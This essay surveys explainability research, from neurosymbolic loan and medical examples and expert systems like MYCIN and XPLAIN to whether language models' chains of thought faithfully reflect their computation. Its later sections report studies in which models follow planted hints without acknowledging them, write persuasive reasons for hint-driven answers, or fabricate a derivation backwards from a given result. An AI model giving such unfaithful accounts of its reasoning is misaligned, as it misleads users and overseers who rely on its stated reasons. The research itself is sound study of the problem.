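Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, wants models to contain readable concepts at "checkpoints", where people can act on them before an output appears. People must be able to understand each checkpoint without a separate interpretation tool, and changing its value must change the computation that follows. In a system that handles refund requests, for example, one checkpoint could hold the refund amount, so that an employee could correct it before the company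 pays.

Yang asks for a model that people can read at a few checkpoints rather than throughout. Language models represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, so giving every dimension a single meaning would leave room for only a small fraction of those concepts. With only a few checkpoints, the rest of the network would not have this restriction.

Yang argues for a position but reports no measurements. Yang also acknowledges that someone would have to supply concepts for every subject a language model covers. The Cyc project began building a general knowledge base in the 1980s and, according to Yang, has paused. A bank has an easier task because it needs concepts only for lending.

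### Good reasons that the model did not use

Bennetot, Laurent and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Explainable Neural-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*, share Doran and colleagues' aim but find a serious flaw in their design. The classifier produces the output, while the reasoning engine derives an explanation from a knowledge base that somebody else wrote. Because nothing connects the two, the explanation shows what the model should have learned, which may differ from what it did learn.

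The two loan rules have this flaw. They fit the refusal of the applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 8. But an applicant with an income of 60, a debt of 16 and no missed payments has the same ratio of debt to income, about 27%, so the rules imply a refusal. The bank's formula, which never divides debt by income, gives 60 − 32 = 28, and the bank grants the loan. The first applicant's missed payment does not account for the difference, because that applicant would have scored only 14 with a clean record.

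Under the assumptions used earlier for the Shapley values, the rules justify about 95% of the bank's refusals, but they would also refuse 23% of the people the bank lends to, which someone who checked only refusals could easily miss.

They would also mislead the applicant. Under the rules, a debt of 7.5 would no longer be heavy for someone with an income of 30. But if the applicant paid off 0.5 to reach that level, they would score 5 and be refused again. The explanation therefore fails even Besold and Uckelman's lenient standard, which accepts an approximation only if it helps the person act.

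Chandrasekaran and colleagues run the same risk with their narratives. One narrative describes high blood urea as a sign of cardiorenal syndrome, in which heart and kidney problems worsen each other. A doctor may find this useful, but the tests do not show that the predictor used this connection between the heart and kidneys.

Bennetot and colleagues point out that an outside knowledge base can still reveal mistakes, because its conclusions will sometimes conflict with the model's output. In the pneumonia case, ordinary medical rules would have implied a high risk for patients with asthma, and the conflict would have alerted the hospital. But Bennetot and colleagues assume that the knowledge base is correct, which is doubtful in the loan case. The bank may be right to lend to the applicant with an income of 60, who probably has more left after paying for essentials. Comparing conclusions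 also cannot detect a model that reaches the expected output in a different way.

The objection does not apply if the rules themselves make the decision, as the plan does in Nirenburg and colleagues' robots. If the bank replaced its formula with the two rules, the derivation would be true, but the bank would have to turn away the 23% of current borrowers whom the rules count as heavily indebted. Bennetot and colleagues reject this kind of solution for neural networks because it gives up much of what the network can do.

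### Taking the knowledge from the model

Their remedy is to build the knowledge base from the model. Developers would extract symbolic rules from one network, then use those rules to constrain the training of a second. The reasoning engine would use the extracted rules and the second network's predictions to produce the final output and its explanation.

Bennetot and colleagues illustrate this with a network that writes captions for photographs. If the training photographs often show older people on park benches, the network may write "senior" whenever it detects a bench. The researchers would first look for words that the network uses in similar contexts, such as "man", "teenager", "boy" and "senior", and record them as kinds of person. They would then cover the person in each photograph and penalise the second network by

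C = sum over the J words of (probability of the word − 1/J)²

With four words, the penalty is zero only if each has a probability of 0.25. If the image shows the bench and the network gives "senior" a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the penalty is 0.27. A further penalty applies when the person is visible and the network has low confidence in the correct word. Together, these penalties should train the network to rely on the person instead of the bench.

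The proposal addresses a real source of error, but Bennetot and colleagues had not yet tested it on realistic data. Their sample explanation states that the system recognised a person, that a person can be a man, a teenager, a boy or a senior, and that the system is confident this one is a man. It does not mention what in the photograph made the network choose "man". Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that training penalties can make a network more likely to follow a rule but cannot ensure that it will do so on new inputs.

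Rules extracted from a model may also lose what made the original proposal attractive. Perfect rules extracted from the bank's model would amount to its formula: for people with clean records, refuse if income is less than twice the debt plus 20. This rule is faithful to the model but doesn't explain why lenders worry about debt. Rules extracted from the pneumonia model would include one stating that asthma lowers the risk of death, and a reader would need outside medical knowledge to see the problem.

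It therefore seems better to keep both sets of rules and label them separately. The extracted rules describe what the model does, and the outside knowledge helps people judge whether that makes sense. Both are needed under Chari and colleagues' definition, in which an explanation must cover how the system works, the specific decision and the knowledge used.

### Where the symbols come from

Even if explicit rules determine the final decision, the symbols they work on often come from a neural network. Marra and colleagues, who support such neurosymbolic systems, concede that the symbolic part of an explanation does not show how the network produced its symbols. The explanation is faithful only to the reasoning that comes afterwards.

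Suppose the bank does decide by its two rules, but a network estimates each applicant's debt from their bank statements. It estimates a debt of 8 for an applicant with an income of 30, and the rules lead to a refusal. The derivation from 8 to the refusal is exact, but it won't show whether the network mistook a transfer between the applicant's own accounts for a loan. The network may also attach the wrong meaning to a symbol and still help produce correct decisions, a fault researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

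The applicant can still dispute the visible symbol by showing that they owe only 3, and the bank can then replace the 8 and rerun the rules. Marra and colleagues count this ability to correct intermediate symbols among the main advantages of the approach. The bank would need other methods, such as mechanistic interpretability, to find out why the network made the mistake.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) propose telling people which parts of an explanation they can rely on. In their example, a drug manufacturer finds a defect, and a formal model of the company's procedures determines that the next step is to classify its severity. A language model uses the reports to classify the defect as "minor", "major" or "critical". Another component checks that the answer has a permitted form and that a critical defect triggers a notice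 to the regulator.

An auditor can then establish exactly why the classification happened at that point and whether it passed the checks. But the language model's account of why it chose "major" may not match the computation behind the choice. Rombach and colleagues want the explanation to mark this difference, though they offer a research agenda and have not built the complete system. In the loan case, the bank would mark the step from a debt of 8 to the refusal as certain, and the 8 as the network's estimate.

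## Whether a readable mechanism is enough

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s ran on hand-written rules, so a user could in principle read everything that led to an answer. Two researchers who tried to explain these systems found that much of what users wanted to know was not in the rules, which suggests that an explanation requires more than a readable mechanism. Later experiments tested whether readable models help people.

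### Asking MYCIN why

MYCIN, a Stanford University program, advised doctors on infections. It asked about the patient, worked out which organisms were probably responsible and recommended drugs. One of its rules was that if an organism is round and Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), there is strong evidence, rated 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*.

MYCIN worked backwards. To identify an organism, it looked for rules whose conclusions were about identity. The conditions of those rules became new goals, and the process repeated until it reached facts that only the doctor could supply. Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations* how MYCIN recorded this search as a tree of goals, each with the rules it had tried. The doctor could type WHY to move up the tree or HOW to move down it.

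In one example, MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program prints the rule it is trying to apply: if the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. It has already established the first three conditions. When the doctor types WHY again, the program shows the rule that uses the family to identify the organism. The doctor then types HOW to ask about the oxygen finding, and the program names the rule that produced it. For the Gram stain, it answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor answered.

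MYCIN's developers built every rule from a library of 60 basic functions and gave each function an English template. The program could therefore translate any rule into a sentence, including rules added later, so nobody had to write the explanations separately.

### What GUIDON could not teach

MYCIN's rules seemed suitable for teaching because they came from specialists and the program did well in formal evaluations. William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, built a tutoring program called GUIDON to teach the rules to medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, he reports his surprise at how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student.

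His best-known example is a rule about an antibiotic: if the patient is less than eight years old, don't prescribe tetracycline. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls that he knew what all the words meant but could not understand why the rule was correct. The missing reasons form a chain:

tetracycline in a young child → the drug builds up in growing bones → the teeth discolour permanently → this is an undesirable change → don't give the drug

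MYCIN's rules contained only the two ends of the chain. The program had no information about teeth, so a student could not learn about them by typing WHY repeatedly.

The missing steps matter in unusual cases. If an infection might kill a child and tetracycline would cure it, a doctor who knows that the rule against giving the drug to children protects their teeth can decide to break the rule. Clancey also describes a kind of meningitis that patients normally caught in the San Joaquin Valley, but which appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who had not been there. Freak winds had carried the organism to them. A doctor who understands how the disease spreads can make sense of these cases, but MYCIN's rules could not have diagnosed them.

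When Clancey's team asked doctors to justify rules they followed every day, the doctors often couldn't, or did so slowly and tentatively. The intermediate steps are the same for almost every patient, so an experienced doctor has no need to think about them, and the specialists were not careless to leave them out. Clancey also doubted that adding all the steps to the rules would improve diagnosis, since a doctor usually cannot confirm each one. For example, doctors often use the diagnosis to infer how an organism entered the body, rather than the reverse. The rules that work best for making a diagnosis may therefore be poor for explaining it.

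Adding reasons also raises the problem of where to stop, since the tetracycline chain could continue down to the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone. Clancey thought an explanation could stop once it reached something the listener already accepted, such as that people don't want black teeth. He applied this idea in a small program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by relating each to a familiar story: an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For example, it explained the rule about alcoholism by stating that alcoholics can inhale organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs and have weaker defences.

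### Strategy in the order of the clauses

Clancey found a second gap in the rule about alcoholism, which has five conditions:

```
1. the infection is meningitis
2. only circumstantial evidence is available
3. the meningitis is bacterial
4. the patient is older than 17
5. the patient is an alcoholic
```

Although the order of conditions joined by "and" makes no difference in logic, it mattered in MYCIN because the program checked them from top to bottom and asked the doctor questions as it went. In one rule, meningitis came before bacterial meningitis so that the program would move from the general disease to the specific one, and age came before alcoholism so that it would not ask whether a small child drank. These were good reasons, but the rule recorded only the resulting order, so MYCIN could not explain why it considered meningitis first.

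Other parts of the order were arbitrary. When several rules applied to the same goal, MYCIN tried them in numerical order, which was the order people had entered them. A student watching the questions could not tell which parts of the sequence reflected good medical practice and which were accidental. Decision trees have a related fault, since the order of their tests can add unnecessary conditions to an applicant's path.

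Students had trouble with MYCIN's rules, and *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) reports that anyone who had not written the rules also found them difficult to modify. Clancey's remedy was a new program, NEOMYCIN, that kept the strategy separate from the medical knowledge. One of its strategic rules is "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them." A separate classification of diseases lists which causes of bacterial meningitis are unusual. A program can print both, and a student can apply the strategy to other diseases. Separating them took many hours of consultation with the people who had written the original rules, which suggests how much of MYCIN's design only they knew.

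### Recording the reasons while writing the program

William Swartout came to a similar conclusion at MIT while working on a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to its toxic dose. The program could translate its own code into English. For a patient with too much calcium in the blood, it would report that it set the "factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia" to 0.75 and added hypercalcemia to the reasons for reduction. This was accurate, but it only implied that the program was lowering the dose, and it did not explain why calcium mattered. It also included bookkeeping that only the computer needed.

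In 1979 Swartout asked medical students and junior doctors to use the program and say aloud any questions they had. He didn't analyze the questions formally, but he noticed three types. Some people asked how the program calculated something, which is the only type of question that translating the code answers. Others asked why its advice was reasonable, such as why it recommended a temporary reduction before surgery. The rest were unsure what the program's questions meant. One didn't know whether kidney function counted as "stable" if it was abnormal but not changing.

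Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, traces the problem to the way people write programs. The programmer needs medical knowledge to decide what the code should do, but the code can run without it. Swartout compares this to following a cake recipe, which works even if the cook doesn't know what the baking powder is for.

XPLAIN avoids this problem by having a computer write the advice program and record the reasoning behind it. It starts with two stores of knowledge. One holds facts about the heart. High calcium, low potassium and digitalis itself all make it more likely that the wrong part of the heart will take over setting its rhythm, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous rhythm disturbance. The other holds general principles of treatment, such as giving less of a drug to a patient whose condition worsens its dangerous effects.

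The computer starts with the goal of administering digitalis and divides it into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate poisoning. It finds the principle that serves this goal and searches the facts for conditions that share a dangerous effect with digitalis. It finds two, calcium and potassium, and writes a check for each. It then saves the tree of goals and the matching facts.

When the finished program prompts for a patient's potassium level and the doctor types "why", it can use this record to explain that low potassium and digitalis have the same effect on the heart's rhythm, that this may cause fibrillation, and that the program will therefore reduce the dose if potassium is low. If it then prompts for the calcium level and the doctor types "why" again, it gives a shorter answer that notes the similarity between the two cases.

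The method has limits even for hand-written programs. XPLAIN cannot clarify what a term like "stable" means. The developer supplies any numerical weights it needs, so its record can justify lowering the dose but probably not the size of the reduction.

It is harder still to apply to machine learning. If the bank's managers wrote the loan formula themselves, they could record that they subtract debt because repayments leave a borrower less money for a new loan. If a program learned the formula from old records, there may be no such reason, and one supplied afterwards might be wrong.

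### Testing readable models on people

Clancey and Swartout showed what readable programs leave out. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested a separate question, whether people make better use of a model when they can read it. The researchers ran four experiments with 3,800 people and published their hypotheses in advance.

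Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that, like the loan formula, added up weighted inputs. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment and either showed or hid its weights, and the fifth had no model. The researchers chose apartments for which the models' rounded predictions were almost always the same, so any difference between the groups with a model came from how the model looked rather than its accuracy.

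For each apartment, people first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who could see the two-input model's weights were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than other people followed an eight-input model whose weights were hidden. The model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to copy its predictions.

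The last two apartments tested whether people would correct a model's mistakes. Each model added $350,000 per bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, gave the same result.

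In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all the apartments before being introduced to the model. This time, seeing the model's weights made no difference to how well they corrected its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that a screen full of numbers had distracted the earlier participants from the odd apartment. Alternatively, people who could predict the model's high price may have become attached to that figure.

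To find out, the researchers ran a fourth experiment with 800 people, who were not asked to guess the model's prediction. Some participants also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights did worse again when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference when there was one. Since nobody had guessed the model's prediction beforehand, attachment to such a guess cannot account for this result, and distraction is the more likely cause. The group that saw all eight weights also did worst overall in the first two experiments, although the researchers noticed this only afterwards.

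These results count against the common assumption that showing people how a model works helps them catch its mistakes. But the participants were members of the public, paid a dollar or two to price about a dozen apartments using one kind of model. A loan officer who uses the same formula every day might catch more of its mistakes, or might stop looking at it.

### When learned rules teach people something

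Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people could work with a model in front of them. In 1988, the computer scientist Donald Michie had proposed a more demanding test, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes in terms of three levels of learner. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner communicates what it has learned so well that people can use it themselves.

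In Michie's scheme, a program that learned the loan formula and printed it would be a strong learner. It would be ultra-strong only if loan officers who studied the formula became better at judging new applicants than officers who had studied the same past loans without it. A readable result is therefore an intermediate stage, and whether it has explained anything depends on how well people perform after studying it.

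Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues were the first to run the test, thirty years later, in 2018. They used inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples. Their participants could not learn a certain concept about relationships from examples alone, but could apply it correctly after reading the program's definition. So a machine-learned rule can teach people something they would not have worked out for themselves. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, people understood complicated rules less well, and unnamed concepts in the rules also affected their understanding.

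The next study found that such rules can also do harm. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, define the effect of an explanation as

accuracy after studying the explanation − accuracy after studying only the examples

A negative result means people would have been better off without the explanation. The researchers first taught people noughts and crosses and found no consistent effect in three trials, partly because many adults already played well. They then disguised it as the Island Game, which has the same structure but a different-looking board. Players win by capturing all three territories on one island or three territories with the same resource.

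A program learned winning rules for the first player. To win in two moves, a player should make a move that leaves them with two "pairs" and their opponent with none. A pair is two captured territories in a potential winning set whose third territory is still free. The opponent can block only one pair. The rule for winning in three moves is much longer, because it describes the position after each move and then includes the whole two-move rule.

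The researchers recruited 90 people online and analysed the 58 who had started with middling scores. Half of them practised with the answers alone, and half also read explanations based on the rules. The explanations had no clear effect on performance in positions that a player could win in one move. In two-move positions, people who had read them did better than the others (p = 0.028). In three-move positions, the readers' performance got worse (p = 0.005).

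Ai and colleagues conclude that a rule helps only inside a "cognitive window", where it is short enough to learn and takes less effort to apply than working out the answer directly. The one-move rule falls outside the window because looking for the winning move is just as easy. The three-move rule is too long. It has seven clauses, whereas the participants' written descriptions of their strategies suggested that they could manage about two.

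This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers estimated the limit of two clauses from people in the same study, so they still need to test it on others. They also tried the game on students and found no clear effect, but only nine students had suitable starting scores, and only two of those were in the group without explanations.

Language models can now easily turn learned rules into fluent prose, but people may not learn from it. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested an automated process in which some language models wrote explanations of learned logic programs and others scored them. These explanations got higher ratings than those from hand-made templates or from simply prompting a language model, but in a trial with people they gave no advantage over learning without help. Ratings can therefore be a poor guide to whether an explanation teaches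 anything, and this applies to the ratings a language model gave NEURON's medical narratives.

### Leaving out what makes no difference

If long rules overwhelm people, shortening them should help. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) tested two ways to shorten them in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*. One removes details that don't help distinguish the cases. If every flower in a set has spiky leaves, an explanation of why some have a scent can leave out the leaves. The other groups details that lead to the same result, so "lives in water" and "lives in mud" become "lives in water or mud".

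Participants learned to classify imaginary flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each, they saw two examples with explanations and then classified six new cases without explanations. Their explanations were complete, grouped, trimmed, or both grouped and trimmed. Saribatur and colleagues report 99 participants, but their four groups add up to 97. One group had 44 people, and the others had between 15 and 19 each.

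People who read grouped explanations classified new cases more accurately than people who read complete ones, whether or not the explanations were also trimmed. Trimming alone did not significantly improve accuracy. People whose explanations were both grouped and trimmed answered faster than people who read complete explanations and people whose explanations were only grouped. Saribatur and colleagues credit trimming with the gain in speed, but people whose explanations were only trimmed were not significantly faster than people who read complete ones. That trimmed-only group had just 15 people, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

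None of the changes significantly affected how confident people felt or how useful they found the explanations. As in the 2025 trial, people's opinions of an explanation were a poor guide to what they learned from it.

The study supports the idea that the form of a symbolic explanation matters as well as its truth. But a shortened rule is reliable only for the cases it was shortened for. The full rule for flowers requires spiky leaves, so anyone who learned the short version would misclassify a flower with smooth leaves. Similarly, if all the applicants at a bank branch had missed a payment, the branch could tell them that they need an income 30 above twice their debt. That rule would be correct for them but wrong for an applicant who had never missed a payment.

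### What a defender of transparency can answer

Rudin and others who favour readable models can fairly reply to Clancey and Swartout that they never claimed a mechanism explains why the world is as it is. An opaque model would also leave out the damage to children's teeth, and it would hide the rule about tetracycline as well. Clancey could ask what was missing from the rule only because he could read it.

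A defender might add that MYCIN as a whole was not transparent, since nobody could follow all its rules at once. This is a fair answer to the problem of hidden strategy, which arises from how rules interact. But it doesn't resolve the problem with the tetracycline rule, because that rule is a single line and Clancey still couldn't see why it was right.

The apartment experiments also provide evidence for readable models. To design their traps, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the model's weights to find apartments it would price badly, which they say would have been much harder with an opaque model. Those same weights distracted the participants, but one analyst who finds such a fault can correct it for everyone, even if no ordinary user ever reads the formula. The EU's highest court made a similar distinction when it ruled that a complex formula is not an explanation for a customer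 but let officials examine the details.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore recommend keeping readable models but changing how people see them. Users could make their own estimate first, see the weights only on request, and get a warning about unusual cases. The warning worked in their experiment, but they had written it themselves, knowing which apartments were unusual. A bank would need another program to spot unusual applicants, and that program could also make mistakes.

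By 1993 Clancey no longer thought that a system could be a "glass box" in itself, because whether it is one depends on how its design fits its users' practices. He wrote that if he could start again, he would give students MYCIN itself and challenge them to defeat it by finding patients in the clinic whose cases it got wrong and explaining why it failed.

A bank could give its loan officers the same exercise. Officers who had read the formula might think of an applicant with an income of 40, no debt and a job that ends next month. This applicant would score 40, twice the minimum needed.

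## Whether an explanation must match how the output was produced

A language model can write fluent reasons for any answer it gives, but those reasons may not be what produced the answer. Esposito sees no harm in one process making a decision and another explaining it, but many researchers who study language models disagree.

A model can describe its reasons after answering, if someone asks, or it can write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text that comes before the answer. Only the chain of thought can affect the answer, because its steps become part of the input the model uses to generate the answer.

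Suppose the bank uses a language model to decide on loan applications. The file of the applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 8 and a missed payment also contains a note from the branch manager: "I would turn this one down." The model writes that a debt of 8 is heavy for someone who earns 30, and refuses the loan. The applicant would read the same explanation whether the refusal was due to the debt or to the note. If it was due to the note, the model would have produced some reason to refuse anyone with such a note in their file.

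### Four conditions for a faithful chain

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue against treating a chain of thought as an explanation without further checks. They call an explanation faithful if it is a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation, which researchers test by swapping values inside a network. They divide this standard into four conditions and illustrate some of them with a model that works out the third side (13) and perimeter (30) of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12.

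The first condition, causal relevance, requires each step to affect the answer. If someone replaces a statement with its opposite and the answer stays the same, the statement was irrelevant. Causal dependence requires the answer to come only from the written steps. Suppose the prompt contains the false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. A model that applies Pythagoras's theorem correctly but then copies the 32 without mentioning the hint has not written down the real reason for its answer.

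To be complete, the chain must include every critical cause, but not every internal calculation. To be sound, it must follow proper standards of reasoning, such as logic or the law. For example, a chain is unsound if it gives the third side of a triangle as 16 but then adds 13 to the other two sides to find the perimeter. If the total is right, some computation that the model did not write down must have corrected the mistake.

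Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary, but they also write that soundness is not strictly required, because a model's own reasoning can be bad. The second statement seems right. A reasoning chain that ended "this patient has asthma, so the risk is low" would accurately describe the pneumonia model's faulty rule, and the hospital would badly need to read it.

Causal relevance is also hard to test when more than one reason is enough to produce the output. An applicant with an income of 15 and a debt of 45 earns too little for a loan and also owes too much. If a chain gives both reasons, reversing either one alone leaves the refusal in place, so the test would count two true reasons as irrelevant. Language models often have similar backups, and Barez and colleagues note that when researchers block one route through a network, another can take over. In one experiment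 they describe, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" and the model still gave 12 as the square root of 144. The unchanged answer doesn't prove that the step played no part in producing the original one.

### Hints that go unmentioned

In the most common test, researchers put a hint in the prompt, pick out the cases where it changed the model's answer, and check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

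In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts containing example multiple-choice questions in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models often followed this pattern when answering new questions, but their explanations did not mention it. When the pattern pointed to wrong answers, the models wrote detailed arguments for those answers, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether two models trained to reason at length acknowledged using hints placed in their prompts. Among the cases where the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

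Newer results are better but vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with published weights on 498 questions. When a hint influenced an answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Model size made little difference. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the increase partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The rate also depends on the scoring method. Across all the models, one method gave 69.7% and another gave 82.6% for the same answers.

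The kind of hint also made a large difference:

| What the hint claimed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone found this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

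The manager's note is most like the professor's opinion, which the models left out of their reasoning almost half the time. An applicant might be even less likely to learn of the note, because companies can show customers the final reply without the reasoning. Using a rougher method, counting keywords, Young found mentions of the hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but the prompts told them to select exactly one answer, so a short reply without reasons was a natural response.

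Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested whether models notice the hints they leave out of their explanations. Eleven models mentioned a hint in 20.7% of trials, but when Mehta asked whether they had noticed any hints, they answered yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them. The evidence is weak because the hint was still in the conversation when Mehta asked, so a model could have found it then. The 20.7% rate also covers trials in which the model ignored the hint, and omitting a hint that had no influence does not make a chain of reasoning unfaithful.

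As a remedy, Mehta instructed the models to look for hints and report them. The models then mentioned every hint, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none, and their accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points. If the bank told its model to disclose any outside influence, many applicants might read about influences that did not exist.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Hint tests compare a model's text with its behaviour, whereas Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compared the text with the model's internal computation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and traced which internal features contributed to the answer. Some features worked like a lookup table, with entries such as "add something near 36 to something near 60". Others calculated the addition. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding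 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

Barez and colleagues treat this as an omission, since the description leaves out the lookup table. The description may also be false, depending on whether the features that calculated the addition did anything like carrying. It came after the answer, so it could not have been part of the calculation. The model had presumably learned from its training text how people explain addition, and it could repeat that explanation without any access to its own workings.

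In another of Lindsey's cases, Claude invented a derivation. The researchers gave it a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and it wrote out steps that reached 4 through an intermediate value of 0.8. By tracing the computation, they found that Claude had worked backwards from 4 and chosen 0.8 because it would lead there, although the written steps presented 4 as the result of 0.8.

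Researchers often overlook this risk. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers about chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025 and had a language model classify excerpts from them. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or a safety claim depended on the chain being a true account of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers. A hospital that used such a system to find out why a diagnosis was wrong might correct a step the model never took.

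### Leaving something out and getting it wrong

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replied to an earlier version of Barez and colleagues' argument, circulated the same year. They argued that hint tests fail to distinguish incomplete explanations from false ones. A network carries out many computations at once, and a chain of thought has to compress them into a sequence of sentences, so it always leaves something out. A chain that omits the manager's note but correctly reports that the debt counted against the applicant is incomplete, whereas one that gives a recent house move as the reason is false.

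They first repeated the usual test on three small models. The hint was a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in metadata, or black squares that marked one option. At least 80% of the chains failed. They then gave the failed chains two other tests.

One test replaces the whole chain with three dots, and the chain passes if the answer changes, since that shows the chain mattered. In many settings more than 20% of the failed chains passed this test, and in one setting 60% did. The other test trains the model to forget a single step and then checks whether its answer changes. For one of the Llama models, at least half of the chains suitable for this test passed on every task. However, a chain passes if just one of its steps matters, so the other steps could still have no effect on the answer.

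Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's influence travels through the written text. In the loan case, someone would first have the model reason about the file without the manager's note. They would then make two comparisons:

direct effect = change in the chance of refusal when the note is added but the original reasoning stays

indirect effect = change in the chance of refusal when the note stays out but the reasoning written under its influence goes in

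When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on every task, even though the chains did not mention the professor. So these chains influenced the decision rather than only justifying it afterward.

But this result is consistent with both the best and the worst interpretations of the loan case. Suppose the note leads the model to write a one-sided argument about debt, and that argument leads it to refuse the loan. The indirect effect would be large, but the applicant would still spend their appeal arguing about debt, unaware that the model wrote the argument only because of the note.

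Their last test uses repetition. If a chain omits a hint only for lack of space, another attempt may include it. Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 responses per question and kept those that followed the hint. If n responses followed it and c of those mentioned it, the chance of at least one mention in k attempts is

1 − (ways to choose k responses from the n − c without a mention) / (ways to choose k responses from all n)

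Google's Gemma model came close to 0.9 with 16 attempts when the hint was the professor's opinion, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. Extra attempts hardly helped any of the three when the hint was metadata or black squares. Qwen-3-32B, a larger model trained to reason, improved on all three kinds of hint, but most on the professor's opinion. Zaman and Srivastava infer that chains of thought that omit the professor's opinion are mostly incomplete, and that omitting the other hints is closer to real unfaithfulness.

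The inference is weaker than the contrast suggests, because different rates of mention could produce both results without any difference in kind. A model that mentioned the professor in a random 13% of its responses would also reach about 0.9 after 16 attempts, and one that mentioned the metadata once in a thousand responses would stay below 0.02. The language model that judged whether a chain mentioned the hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it missed 69% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots and forgetting tests on chains that contained no words from the hint, and got the same results. But the repetition test needs only one mention in 16 attempts, so false reports from the judge could easily inflate its score. The test also allows 16 attempts, whereas an applicant receives one explanation.

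The main distinction still holds. Barez and colleagues accept in their current version that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, and they draw a similar distinction when they call some chains "lossy, not false". But they reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous. For the applicant, how serious an omission is depends on what is missing. Leaving out how the model weighed two similar debts would do little harm, but leaving out the note would hide the one thing the applicant could have complained about.

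### Problems too hard to solve silently

Some researchers expect chains of thought to be more faithful on hard problems. A model can add 36 and 59 without writing anything down, but on a longer task it may need to store intermediate results in the text, which makes the chain part of the computation. Barez and colleagues accept that this can happen and recommend judging faithfulness task by task. They also describe experiments in which models solved more problems after researchers added meaningless dots to the text, so part of the benefit of a chain may come from the extra computing steps rather than the words.

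### Explanations to act on

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, propose judging language models' explanations of their own answers partly by whether they help people make better decisions. They consider these explanations highly plausible but "questionably faithful", and doubt that current tests can settle how faithful they are. For example, removing a comma from a prompt can change a model's answer, so when an answer changes after researchers add a hint, the hint may not be the reason.

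They suggest using the text as a set of arguments for a person to weigh. A medical model could list the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. This avoids much of the problem, because how the model came to write the text matters less when a person makes the decision. If the loan officer decides, the officer can explain the decision, and the model's text only has to contain good arguments and correct facts.

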